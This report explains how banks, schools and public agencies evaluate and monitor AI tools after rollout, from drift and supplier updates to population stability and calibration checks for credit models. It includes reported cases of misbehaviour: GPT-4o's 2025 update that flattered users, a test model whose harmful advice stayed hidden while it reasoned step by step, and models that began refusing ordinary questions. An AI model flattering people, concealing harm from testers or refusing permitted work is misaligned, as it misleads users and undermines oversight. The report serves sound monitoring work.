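# Evaluating and owning AI tools after rollout in banks, schools and public agencies

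## AI tools in banks, schools and public agencies, and what evaluating them after rollout means

Banks, schools and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, to tutor pupils, to choose tax returns for audit and to answer questions from staff and the public. An institution usually tests and approves such a tool before rolling it out. Post-deployment evaluation is any test, measurement or review of the tool after it enters real use. Approval is based on evidence from one point in time, and the tool's results can change afterwards. The cases it receives may change (data drift), the relationship between those cases and the outcome it predicts may change (concept drift), or a supplier may replace the underlying model.

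Credit scores are the oldest of these tools in banking. A lender feeds an applicant's payment history, debts and similar data into a statistical model and gets back a number that ranks the applicant by risk of not repaying. The FICO score, common in the United States, runs from 300 to 850. Banks similarly score card payments for fraud, within a fraction of a second, and hold or decline any that look suspicious. Many also run assistants that answer customers' questions about balances and fees, and chatbots that help staff search internal policies.

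In schools, tutoring programs such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo guide pupils through problems. Grading tools suggest marks and comments for essays. Student-safety tools scan what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence and alert staff. Tax authorities and benefit agencies use AI to score returns and claims and choose which ones officials should examine, and some agencies offer chatbots to the public. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that incorrect answers from the US tax agency's chatbots could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. Wrongly stopping a benefit does far more damage than giving a clumsy answer about opening hours, so institutions often sort their uses of AI into risk tiers that determine how much testing and review each use gets.

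The White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI" in websites, reports, policies and other non-statutory documents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still found both terms on agency websites in December. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so both terms cover the same systems, and "AI" is used here.

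### Scoring models and language-model tools

A scoring model is a statistical model that turns data about a person or transaction into a number, such as a default or fraud score. Developers fit it to past cases with known outcomes. It takes a fixed list of inputs, and the same inputs normally give the same score until someone changes the model. The institution picks a cut-off score above which the bank declines the loan or the agency sends the claim to a caseworker.

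Because the score is a prediction, the institution can later check it against what happened. Suppose a bank's model estimates that each of 1,000 borrowers has a 4% chance of default. About 40 should default. If 70 do, the model is probably underestimating the risk. But a loan may take a year or more to go bad. The time between a tool's output and when the right answer is known is called the label delay. If the bank turned an applicant down, it may never learn whether that person would have repaid.

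A language-model tool is a product built on a general text-generating model, usually one run by an outside company. People type whatever they like and get free text back, and the same question can produce different answers when asked twice. Often nothing that happens later shows whether an answer was right, so somebody has to grade it against a reliable source or give that job to another language model, a method practitioners call "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

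A tool's output doesn't always show whether it is a scoring model or a language-model tool, so classifying it requires knowing what model it runs on. An essay grader that returns "4 out of 6" is a language-model tool if it runs on a general text-generating model. Its mark can then vary between runs, and a supplier can change the model. A student-safety filter that reads text is still a scoring model if its developers trained it only to give each message a risk score.

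### From model company to institution

A language-model tool usually reaches an institution through a chain of companies. A model company trains the general model and runs it, or lets a cloud company run it. A product company adds instructions, a search function, filters and a user interface, and sells the result. The bank, school or agency that uses the tool is the deployer. For Khanmigo, OpenAI was the model company, Khan Academy the product company and the school district the deployer. "Supplier" can mean either the model company or the product company. The chain may be much shorter for a scoring model, since many banks build their own.

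GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the UK government's app that answers questions from published government guidance, is unusually well documented. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a transparency record for it in October 2025. Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answers, which the record identifies as a Claude Sonnet 4 model dated 14 May 2025. Amazon's cloud service hosts that model and supplies a second one, Titan, which helps find the relevant pages. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit behind GOV.UK, both built the product and deploys it, and its staff can read the logs and see which model is running. A school that buys a finished tutoring product may not be able to do either.

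GOV.UK Chat has changed models while keeping the same name. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes the first version as "OpenAI powered". By 2026, when PublicTechnology published *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation*, the tool ran on Claude. The public guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), states that the tool runs on the same model as Anthropic's own chatbot but gives no version, so a user could not tell from that page when one Claude model had replaced another.

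### Validation, monitoring, audit and incident reporting

Validation before launch is the testing a team does to decide whether a tool is fit for release. For GOV.UK Chat, GDS wrote sets of user questions, each with an ideal answer, and used them to test successive versions. It also worked with the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, on attempts to trick the tool into giving answers outside its purpose ("jailbreaking"). DSIT lists a data protection assessment and a security check that GDS completed in September 2025, shortly before a limited test in the app.

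A pilot can be both validation and post-deployment evaluation. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and 641 people later asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. The agency drew on the results to decide on a wider release, which is validation. The pilots were also post-deployment evaluation, because members of the public were asking about tax, benefits and visas, and a wrong answer could already have harmed them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise starts the post-deployment period once a system is in "at least partial working operation".

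GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the tool now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If both figures hold for the same questions, then out of 1,000 such questions the tool answers 792 accurately, falls short on 88 and leaves 120 unanswered. Answers that fall short are often incomplete, because GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance. GDS developed the tool and made these measurements itself. It credits the rise both to its data scientists and to better underlying models, so readers cannot tell from the 14-point rise how much any one change contributed. The 90% can still serve as a baseline for comparing later results.

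Monitoring is the part of post-deployment evaluation that runs continuously or repeats on a schedule. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated live monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to review. A single check is evaluation but not monitoring. For example, analysts at the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) read a sample of outputs from the early trial of its chatbot for businesses, which would have been monitoring if they had read a fresh sample every month. Rerunning pre-launch questions once because the supplier has changed the model is also evaluation, and it becomes monitoring if the team repeats it on a schedule, such as every night.

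A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it is harder to classify as monitoring. GOV.UK Chat has one that runs all the time, but it is part of the tool, and blocking one bad answer doesn't show whether bad answers are becoming more common. Monitoring begins when someone counts the blocked answers each week and investigates any rise.

In an audit, people outside the team that runs a tool examine it at a particular time, against a stated standard, and report to someone else, such as a board, a regulator or a legislature. Auditors of GOV.UK Chat might draw a fresh sample of answers, have their own experts grade them and compare the result with GDS's 90%. They might also check whether anyone read the conversations that the live monitoring flagged. An audit is one form of independent review, which is any check, before or after launch, by people who neither built the tool nor depend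 on its use.

An incident report concerns one event. Suppose GOV.UK Chat gave a self-employed person the wrong filing deadline and that person had to pay a penalty. One more error among thousands of answers would barely change the accuracy rate. The incident report would record what the person asked, what the tool answered, which version of the model was running and what harm followed, and it might reveal a kind of mistake that nobody had thought to test for. It has to go to the tool owner, the named individual at the deployer who is accountable for the tool's performance and can have it changed or stopped. DSIT's record lists GOV.UK Chat's senior responsible owner by job title, as the Director of Products and Services.

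### What NIST found about monitoring

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, tries to map this whole activity. It uses "monitoring" for any kind of measurement after deployment, so the term includes everything we call post-deployment evaluation here, including one-off checks.

The researchers began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly by giving the abstracts to three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of more than 250. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations, which are anonymous, come from notes. The report is good evidence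 of what specialists find difficult, but not of how many institutions monitor their tools or how well, which the researchers did not set out to measure. They focused on generative AI but consider the ideas relevant to other kinds.

The report divides monitoring into six kinds. The examples below are illustrations, except for the two results from GOV.UK Chat, which GDS reported.

| Kind of monitoring | What it covers | Example |
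|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Grading a new sample of a chatbot's answers each month and comparing the result with the baseline |
| Operations | Whether the service stays steady | Measuring response time, which averaged 10.7 seconds for GOV.UK Chat |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together, and whether its output is clear and of good quality | Checking whether teachers still read an essay before they accept the proposed mark |
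| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Counting jailbreak attempts: GOV.UK Chat's two pilots drew 508, and its safeguards stopped them all |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and policies | Searching logs for customers' data that a bank may not pass to its supplier |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects beyond the single user | Checking whether fewer eligible people claim a benefit after an agency begins scoring claims |

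The authors acknowledge that the kinds overlap. Human factors produced the widest range of difficulties and took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, so the authors suggest that researchers may have neglected them. People mostly knew what they wanted to measure about functionality but lacked good methods, and they were less sure what to look for when evaluating compliance.

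Participants described some very basic gaps, including a lack of agreed standards for monitoring. One said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked whether anyone had recorded performance baselines, and called for thresholds at which a drop would trigger a review. Correct answers to compare outputs with are often late, expensive or missing. One participant did not know what was supposed to happen after monitoring found an anomaly. A school district with these gaps could see a grading tool's marks fall for a whole term and be unable to tell whether the essays or the tool had got worse.

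Other difficulties come from the supply chain. Model companies do not know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and report back. Deployers complained that they could not see what outside applications do with their data. Activity logs can be hard to share because they may contain personal data that the law forbids a deployer to share without consent. Staff who have an approved tool may still ask a chatbot some of their questions through a personal account, where the institution cannot see them.

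Cost and speed make evaluation harder. Participants struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features in existing products before turning them on. Human reviewers have trouble keeping up as use grows, and qualified people are hard to hire. Asking users is cheaper, but one participant expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys or that only unhappy users would reply. The number of complaints about a tool would then be a poor guide to its error rate.

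The workshops also left open who should monitor AI tools, how often, and who must put things right after an incident. An institution has to answer these questions before it can monitor anything. Participants asked when an AI feature inside ordinary office software needs its own monitoring. They also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, so the distinctions drawn above are working definitions that the field has not settled on.

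## Why a tool's outputs change after rollout

When a grading tool's marks fall over a term, the essays may have got worse, the product company may have edited the tool's instructions, or the model company may have replaced the model. Each cause leaves different evidence, which often only one of the organisations involved can see.

### The causes

Data drift (a change in the cases) and concept drift (a change in how the cases relate to the outcome) can both raise the number of defaults on a bank's loans. Suppose a bank lends to 800 salaried and 200 self-employed borrowers, and its scoring model correctly puts their chances of default at 2% and 7%. The model predicts 16 + 14 = 30 defaults. Data drift occurs if the bank launches a phone app that attracts more self-employed people, and the next thousand borrowers split 500 and 500. The model now predicts 10 + 35 = 45 defaults, and about 45 borrowers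 do default, because its estimates for both groups are still correct. Concept drift occurs if the mix stays at 800 and 200 but a recession raises the self-employed default rate to 12%. About 40 borrowers then default, while the model still predicts 30.

The bank can detect data drift as soon as applications arrive, using the drift statistics in the next section. It can detect concept drift only after the label delay, when loans go bad. Data drift causes errors when the new cases are unlike any in the data developers used to build the model. If that data had included no self-employed borrowers, the 7% would have been little better than a guess.

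Something like concept drift also affects language-model tools. When a legislature changes a benefit rule, a chatbot's correct answer can become wrong overnight, even if its wording stays the same. The agency's policy staff know the date of the new rule, but the model company probably doesn't.

Retraining means fitting a model again, usually on newer cases. If a company retrains its student-safety filter on this year's messages, a slang phrase that used to trigger an alert may no longer do so. The school can see that alerts have fallen, but it won't know why unless the company tells it.

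A supplier update is a change the supplier makes to the model or its settings, announced or not. The product usually keeps its name, as GOV.UK Chat did. A bank that buys a finished assistant may learn of the change only if the product company tells it.

A language-model tool's outputs can change even when the model stays the same, because the tool's instructions, filters or retrieved documents can be edited. If a bank tells its customer assistant to keep answers short, the assistant may start leaving out the sentence about overdraft fees. Whoever made the edit knows about it, but people elsewhere in the bank may not. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a similar instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, in April 2026. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one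 measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. In the preceding weeks, it had also lowered the default amount of reasoning and introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one general decline.

Faults and changes in the supplier's computers can also alter answers, even when the model name shown to customers stays the same. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error in August 2025 sent 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine adjustment then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests did not detect the drop in quality, partly because the model often recovers from isolated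 mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

A tool's outputs can vary from run to run even when the tool hasn't changed. Language models pick each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary with how busy the supplier's servers are. A pupil who submits the same essay twice may get a 4 and then a 5. Anyone can check for this by repeating the question, and Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that testers should always do this first. If two samples from an unchanged model differ by two percentage points, a two-point difference between March and June is not evidence that the model has changed.

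Staff can also change how they use a tool. Bank employees who first asked an assistant to find a lending policy may later ask it whether a particular customer qualifies, which is a harder question. The logs would show that shift, but not whether teachers have stopped reading essays before accepting a tool's proposed marks. If they have, the tool's outputs stay the same but more of its errors reach pupils, and only someone in the school is likely to notice.

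### One changed answer with four possible causes

A benefits chatbot might answer in March that claimants have one month to report a change of address, and in June that they have 14 days. This change could have at least four causes.

| Cause | What might have happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed document | Agency staff rewrote the guidance page that the chatbot retrieves | The chatbot gives the old answer again when testers restore the March page |
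| Supplier update | A new model picks out a different sentence from the same page | The logs show a new version, and the old model still answers "one month" from the same page and instructions |
| Randomness | The page gives deadlines for two benefits, and the chatbot sometimes picks the wrong one | Repeating the question produces both answers, in about the same proportions as in March |
| Changed questions | A new link brings in people who are asking about a different benefit | The March question, repeated word for word, still gets the March answer |

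Repeating the March question is the easiest way to test whether the chatbot has changed. If it has always answered "one month" 70% of the time and "14 days" 30% of the time, one answer from March and one from June will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though nothing has changed. At those rates, "14 days" should come up about six times in 20 repeats. If it comes up all 20 times, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

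The testers can then restore the March versions of the page, the instructions and the model one at a time, if the agency kept copies and the supplier still offers the old model. If the answer still differs with every recorded part restored, the supplier's servers may have changed, and the agency would have to ask the supplier. These tests don't show which deadline is correct, so someone has to read the regulations to find out.

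### The 2023 ChatGPT study

The best-known early evidence of such changes comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). Chen and his colleagues gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks, with the temperature set to 0.1 to keep randomness low. GPT-4's results changed substantially in those three months, improving on some tasks and worsening on others.

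| Task | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones (correct) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Opinion survey (questions answered) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions (answered directly) | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Programming problems (code ran and passed as delivered) | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing exam (correct) | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions needing several look-ups in Wikipedia (exact match) | 1.2% | 37.8% |

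Between March and June, GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, while GPT-4's fell. GPT-4 did worse partly because it mostly stopped following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step, which had raised its March score by 24.4 points. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They argued that a model gains its abilities in a long, expensive first round of training, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning shapes which abilities it displays. They were responding to the study's first version, which tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks without any skill. They then tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March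 version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite".

The figures in the table come from a revised version of the study, with 500 primes and 500 composites. They support the objection for June, when GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, because giving the same answer every time scores 50% on a balanced test. The March score of 84% is too high for pure guessing. But unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who had removed composites with small factors, Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5. The March model may have identified these easy composites correctly and done no better than chance on the other numbers.

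The objection is also strong for programming. The June GPT-4 tended to put quotation marks around its code for display, which stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, compared with 52% of the March version's. So the newer model was better at programming but worse at providing code in the required form. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that this kind of change can break products built on the model, which is what matters to a bank or an agency.

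Individual answers changed more than average scores did. GPT-4's medical exam score fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Randomness explains some of these changes. When the researchers ran the opinion survey twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of its answers changed.

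### Newer studies of change

Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions of a model, so a customer could have known that it had changed. Researchers have since examined whether an update preserves the old version's correct answers, and whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies "negative flips", questions that a model's old version answered correctly and its new version gets wrong. If an old model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and its successor gets 850, the gain may consist of 90 new correct answers and 40 lost ones. The negative flip rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%. On one set of programming problems, each of five updates to small open models turned between 17 and 40 correct answers into wrong ones, out of the 121 to 296 that the old version had got right. Sheng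 and Lu tried to predict these losses from signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked best across all tasks and updates.

Updates can also affect the models that institutions use for grading. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well text passages answered search queries, and compared the results with human assessors' grades. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human assessors from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. If an agency uses a language model to grade its chatbot, an update to the grader can therefore change the chatbot's measured accuracy even when the chatbot hasn't changed.

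Keeping the same model name only partly protects against changes in a tool's outputs. OpenAI, for example, can switch the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" to a newer model at any time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how the model under that name responded to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. They compared their October 2025 results with another project's August results, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had reversed.

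A tool's outputs can change even when it is pinned to a dated model version, though pinning should make this less likely. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an experiment on "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" showed a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers concluded by elimination, from this single case, that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a subtler shift under a pinned version. Between June and August, the model began refusing two questions about veterinary cases, and one measured bias halved while a related one held steady.

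The broadest survey suggests that hosted models do change after rollout, but that this varies a great deal between hosting companies. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software sends requests to a hosted model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first word or word fragment of the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models, which any company can download and host. Two hosting companies declined to share details about the suspected changes, and one of them said it made changes regularly.

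Chauvin and colleagues' method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) report that their monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, whose staff then confirmed that they had switched hardware provider because a machine had failed.

Tests can also miss a change that is already there. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it deliberately harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but when reasoning was switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A bank that tested such a tool with reasoning on, and later turned it off to save money, would not have tested the version it was using.

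### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The industry calls this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly by scoring their responses and training them to produce more like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a component to the score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main part of the score that had limited flattery.

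The update passed OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI staff watched early use of the ChatGPT update and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model had become too flattering. That night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so a teacher whose pupils used ChatGPT that weekend would have had no notice that its essay feedback might become more flattering.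 The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Changed, worse and harmful results

A changed result is simply different from the one before. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, measures change as the share of requests for which two successive versions choose a different type of outcome:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If a new version of a benefits chatbot passes 60 of 1,000 test questions to staff that the old one answered, and treats the rest as before, D is 6%. That may be an improvement if the old version got those 60 wrong. D also misses some important changes, such as a chatbot's answer switching from "one month" to "14 days", because both are answers.

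A result is worse if it is less accurate or falls further short of some other standard, and harmful if it leaves someone worse off. Evaluators need a right answer or a grader to identify a worse result. If a tool proposes a wrong mark and the teacher corrects it, the result is worse but doesn't harm the pupil.

An improved model can also cause harm. For example, an agency might receive 10,000 benefit claims a week, of which 200 contain errors. Its scoring model flags 500 claims, including 120 of the faulty ones, and caseworkers can review exactly 500 a week. The agency withholds payment on flagged claims until they are reviewed. A new model flags 600 claims, including 180 of the faulty ones. It is more accurate, misclassifying 440 claims instead of 460, but the caseworkers now fall behind by 100 claims a week. After ten weeks, 1,000 claimants are waiting for their money, and about 700 of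 them made no error. If the agency had checked before the switch how many claims the new model would flag, it could have prevented the backlog by raising the cut-off score or adding caseworkers.

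## Monitoring the scoring models used in lending and fraud detection

A bank can run some checks on a scoring model the day an application or payment arrives, but others depend on whether people repay, which takes months to find out.

| What the bank checks | What it looks for | When it can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing fields, or values that have shifted since developers built the model | At once |
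| Score distribution | More people than before in the low or high score bands | At once |
| Overrides | How often staff approve or refuse someone against the score | At once |
| Differences between groups | Approval rates that differ by, for example, sex or ethnicity | Once enough people have applied |
| Outcomes | Missed payments, defaults and losses | Missed payments within weeks, defaults after months |
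| Ranking power | Whether people with low scores default more often than people with high scores | After the label delay |
| Calibration | Whether about 4% of the people given a 4% risk go on to default | After the label delay |

An input can change while the risk stays the same. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and looks up everyone's credit record for its marketing, every applicant gains an enquiry, and the model marks some of them down although they are no riskier. Shifts in two inputs can also cancel out in the average score, so a bank that watched only that average would miss both.

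Overrides make the other checks harder to interpret. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners, compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off score. If staff approve many applicants who score below the cut-off, the bank's losses depend on staff judgement as well as on the model.

### The population stability index

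Banks usually measure a change in scores with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bands and compare the share of people in each band now with the share when developers built the model:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. Suppose a bank uses four bands.

| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
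|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (riskiest) | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Third | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.667) = 0.041 |
| Highest (safest) | 20% | 10% | −0.10 × ln(0.5) = 0.069 |

The PSI is about 0.25. No contribution can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The index therefore measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the bank's applicants had instead become safer, with the shares moving from 40, 30, 20 and 10% to 20, 30, 30 and 20%, the PSI would also be about 0.25.

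By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace these cut-offs to a credit-scoring text by Lewis. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) also uses 0.25 as its threshold for meaningful drift, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 0.2 as the typical threshold in financial services. The example above comes to 0.248 before rounding, so it is a significant shift under the 0.2 threshold but falls just short of 0.25.

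The cut-offs have little theory behind them. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use them without knowing how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes, and *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) calls them arbitrary constants. The main problem is that chance raises the index much more in small samples than in large ones. If a small lender sorts 100 new applicants into ten equal bands, the PSI will be roughly 0.09 on average even when nothing has changed, and will exceed 0.1 more than a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants, chance adds less than 0.001. The index also becomes infinite if a band that used to contain people is now empty.

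Ordinary significance tests have the opposite fault. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, although few bankers would care about half a percentage point. The PSI for that change is 0.0001. The PSI is therefore a reasonable measure of the size of a shift, provided the bank has enough applicants and doesn't treat 0.1 or 0.25 as a natural boundary.

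### When defaults double and the index stays at zero

The PSI formula contains no default rates. Suppose the bank lends to 1,000 people in the old proportions across the four bands, and the default rates from the lowest band to the highest are 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The model correctly predicts the total of 43 defaults. The table compares two later years.

| | PSI | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults |
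|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0 | 43 | 43 |
| Riskier borrowers: the shares become 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| Recession: the shares stay the same, but default rates double in every band | 0 | 43 | 86 |

The bank gets an alarm in the year its model is right, but not in the year the model misses half the defaults.

Ranking power doesn't reveal the problem either. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a lower score than a randomly chosen person who repaid, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. When default rates double in every band, the AUC in this example only rises from 0.71 to 0.72, because people in the lowest band are still the most likely to default.

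A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates. Here the bank finds the error by comparing 43 with 86. The FDIC manual gives a similar example, in which a chart shows 1 in 20 people with a certain score going bad, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do. The bank can correct this by recalibrating, which means attaching new default rates to the existing scores. Calibration matters most when a bank uses the probability itself, for instance to set an interest rate. A loan priced to break even at a 5% default rate loses money at 10%, even if the model ranks the borrower correctly.

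*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real loans. The researchers trained three types of model on loans made in 2013 through LendingClub, a US online lender, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for those from 2016. The best model's AUC barely changed, from 0.652 to 0.659, but the three models' predicted default rates now differed from the actual rates by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. When the researchers shifted each model's predictions so that their average matched the 2016 default rate, the gap fell to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. A bank could not have made this correction in 2016 because the default rate for that year's loans only became known later.

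Shoeibi and colleagues could not establish why the default rate rose. The dataset leaves out loans that were still being repaid. A 2016 loan that soon defaulted would be included, while one still in repayment might not be, so part of the rise may come from how the data was collected. They also added artificial changes to the data to check whether their tests could detect them. The tests responded clearly only when the change altered about 9% of the outcomes, and then only for one of the three types of model. The stable AUC therefore doesn't rule out a smaller change in how the inputs relate to default.

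### Waiting for outcomes

Lenders often define default as three missed payments within 12 months. In June 2026, a bank would therefore have a full 12-month record only for loans made by June 2025. FICO scores rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over the next 24 months, so checking them fully takes twice as long.

A bank can use early arrears to estimate a year's defaults before the year ends. Suppose that in its launch year, 30 of the 1,000 borrowers were a month behind after three months, and 43 defaulted within the year. If 60 of the next year's borrowers are behind after three months, the bank can expect about 86 defaults (43 × 60/30) and act nine months before the full results arrive. The estimate assumes that the ratio of defaults to early arrears stays the same. A payment holiday would break that assumption, because borrowers in trouble would not be recorded as late.

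Banks can also estimate a model's performance from its own probabilities, without outcome data. Solozobov discusses a popular version, confidence-based performance estimation, and points out that it is circular. It works only while the model is well calibrated. In the recession above, it would give 43 expected defaults, because that is what the scores predict.

### People the bank refused

A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a model only on accepted applicants overstates its performance, because those are the people it considered least risky. If the model wrongly gives low scores to recent immigrants, for example, the bank refuses them and never collects the repayment data that would show the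 error.

Approving a small random sample of people below the cut-off gives the cleanest evidence. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year whose average predicted risk of default is 20%. It approves 500 of them at random for loans of $500 and expects 100 defaults. If only 50 default, the model has been too strict, and the difference is far too large to be chance. If all 100 default and repay nothing, the lender loses $50,000. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes such an experiment by a digital lender in Nigeria, which approved a random 4% of new applicants whatever their score, with first loans of between about $2.75 and $35.75. The same experiment would cost a mortgage lender far more.

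Overrides also produce repayment records for some people below the cut-off, but staff choose those people because something else about them looks good, so their records are a poor guide to the rest. Lenders can also track how refused applicants handle other credit. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does this for people refused a mortgage, by checking whether they had fallen behind on any other kind of credit 24 months later. Nearly all of them had other credit to check, though someone who keeps up with a card bill might still have struggled with a mortgage.

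The cheapest remedy is reject inference, in which analysts estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid and add those estimates to the data. Kozodoi and colleagues tested it on data from a micro-lender that included randomly approved loans, so they could compare the estimates with real outcomes. Reject inference improved the models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation for the missing applicants helped more, and using the corrected figures to choose how many people to accept raised profit by about 8%.

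### Challenger models

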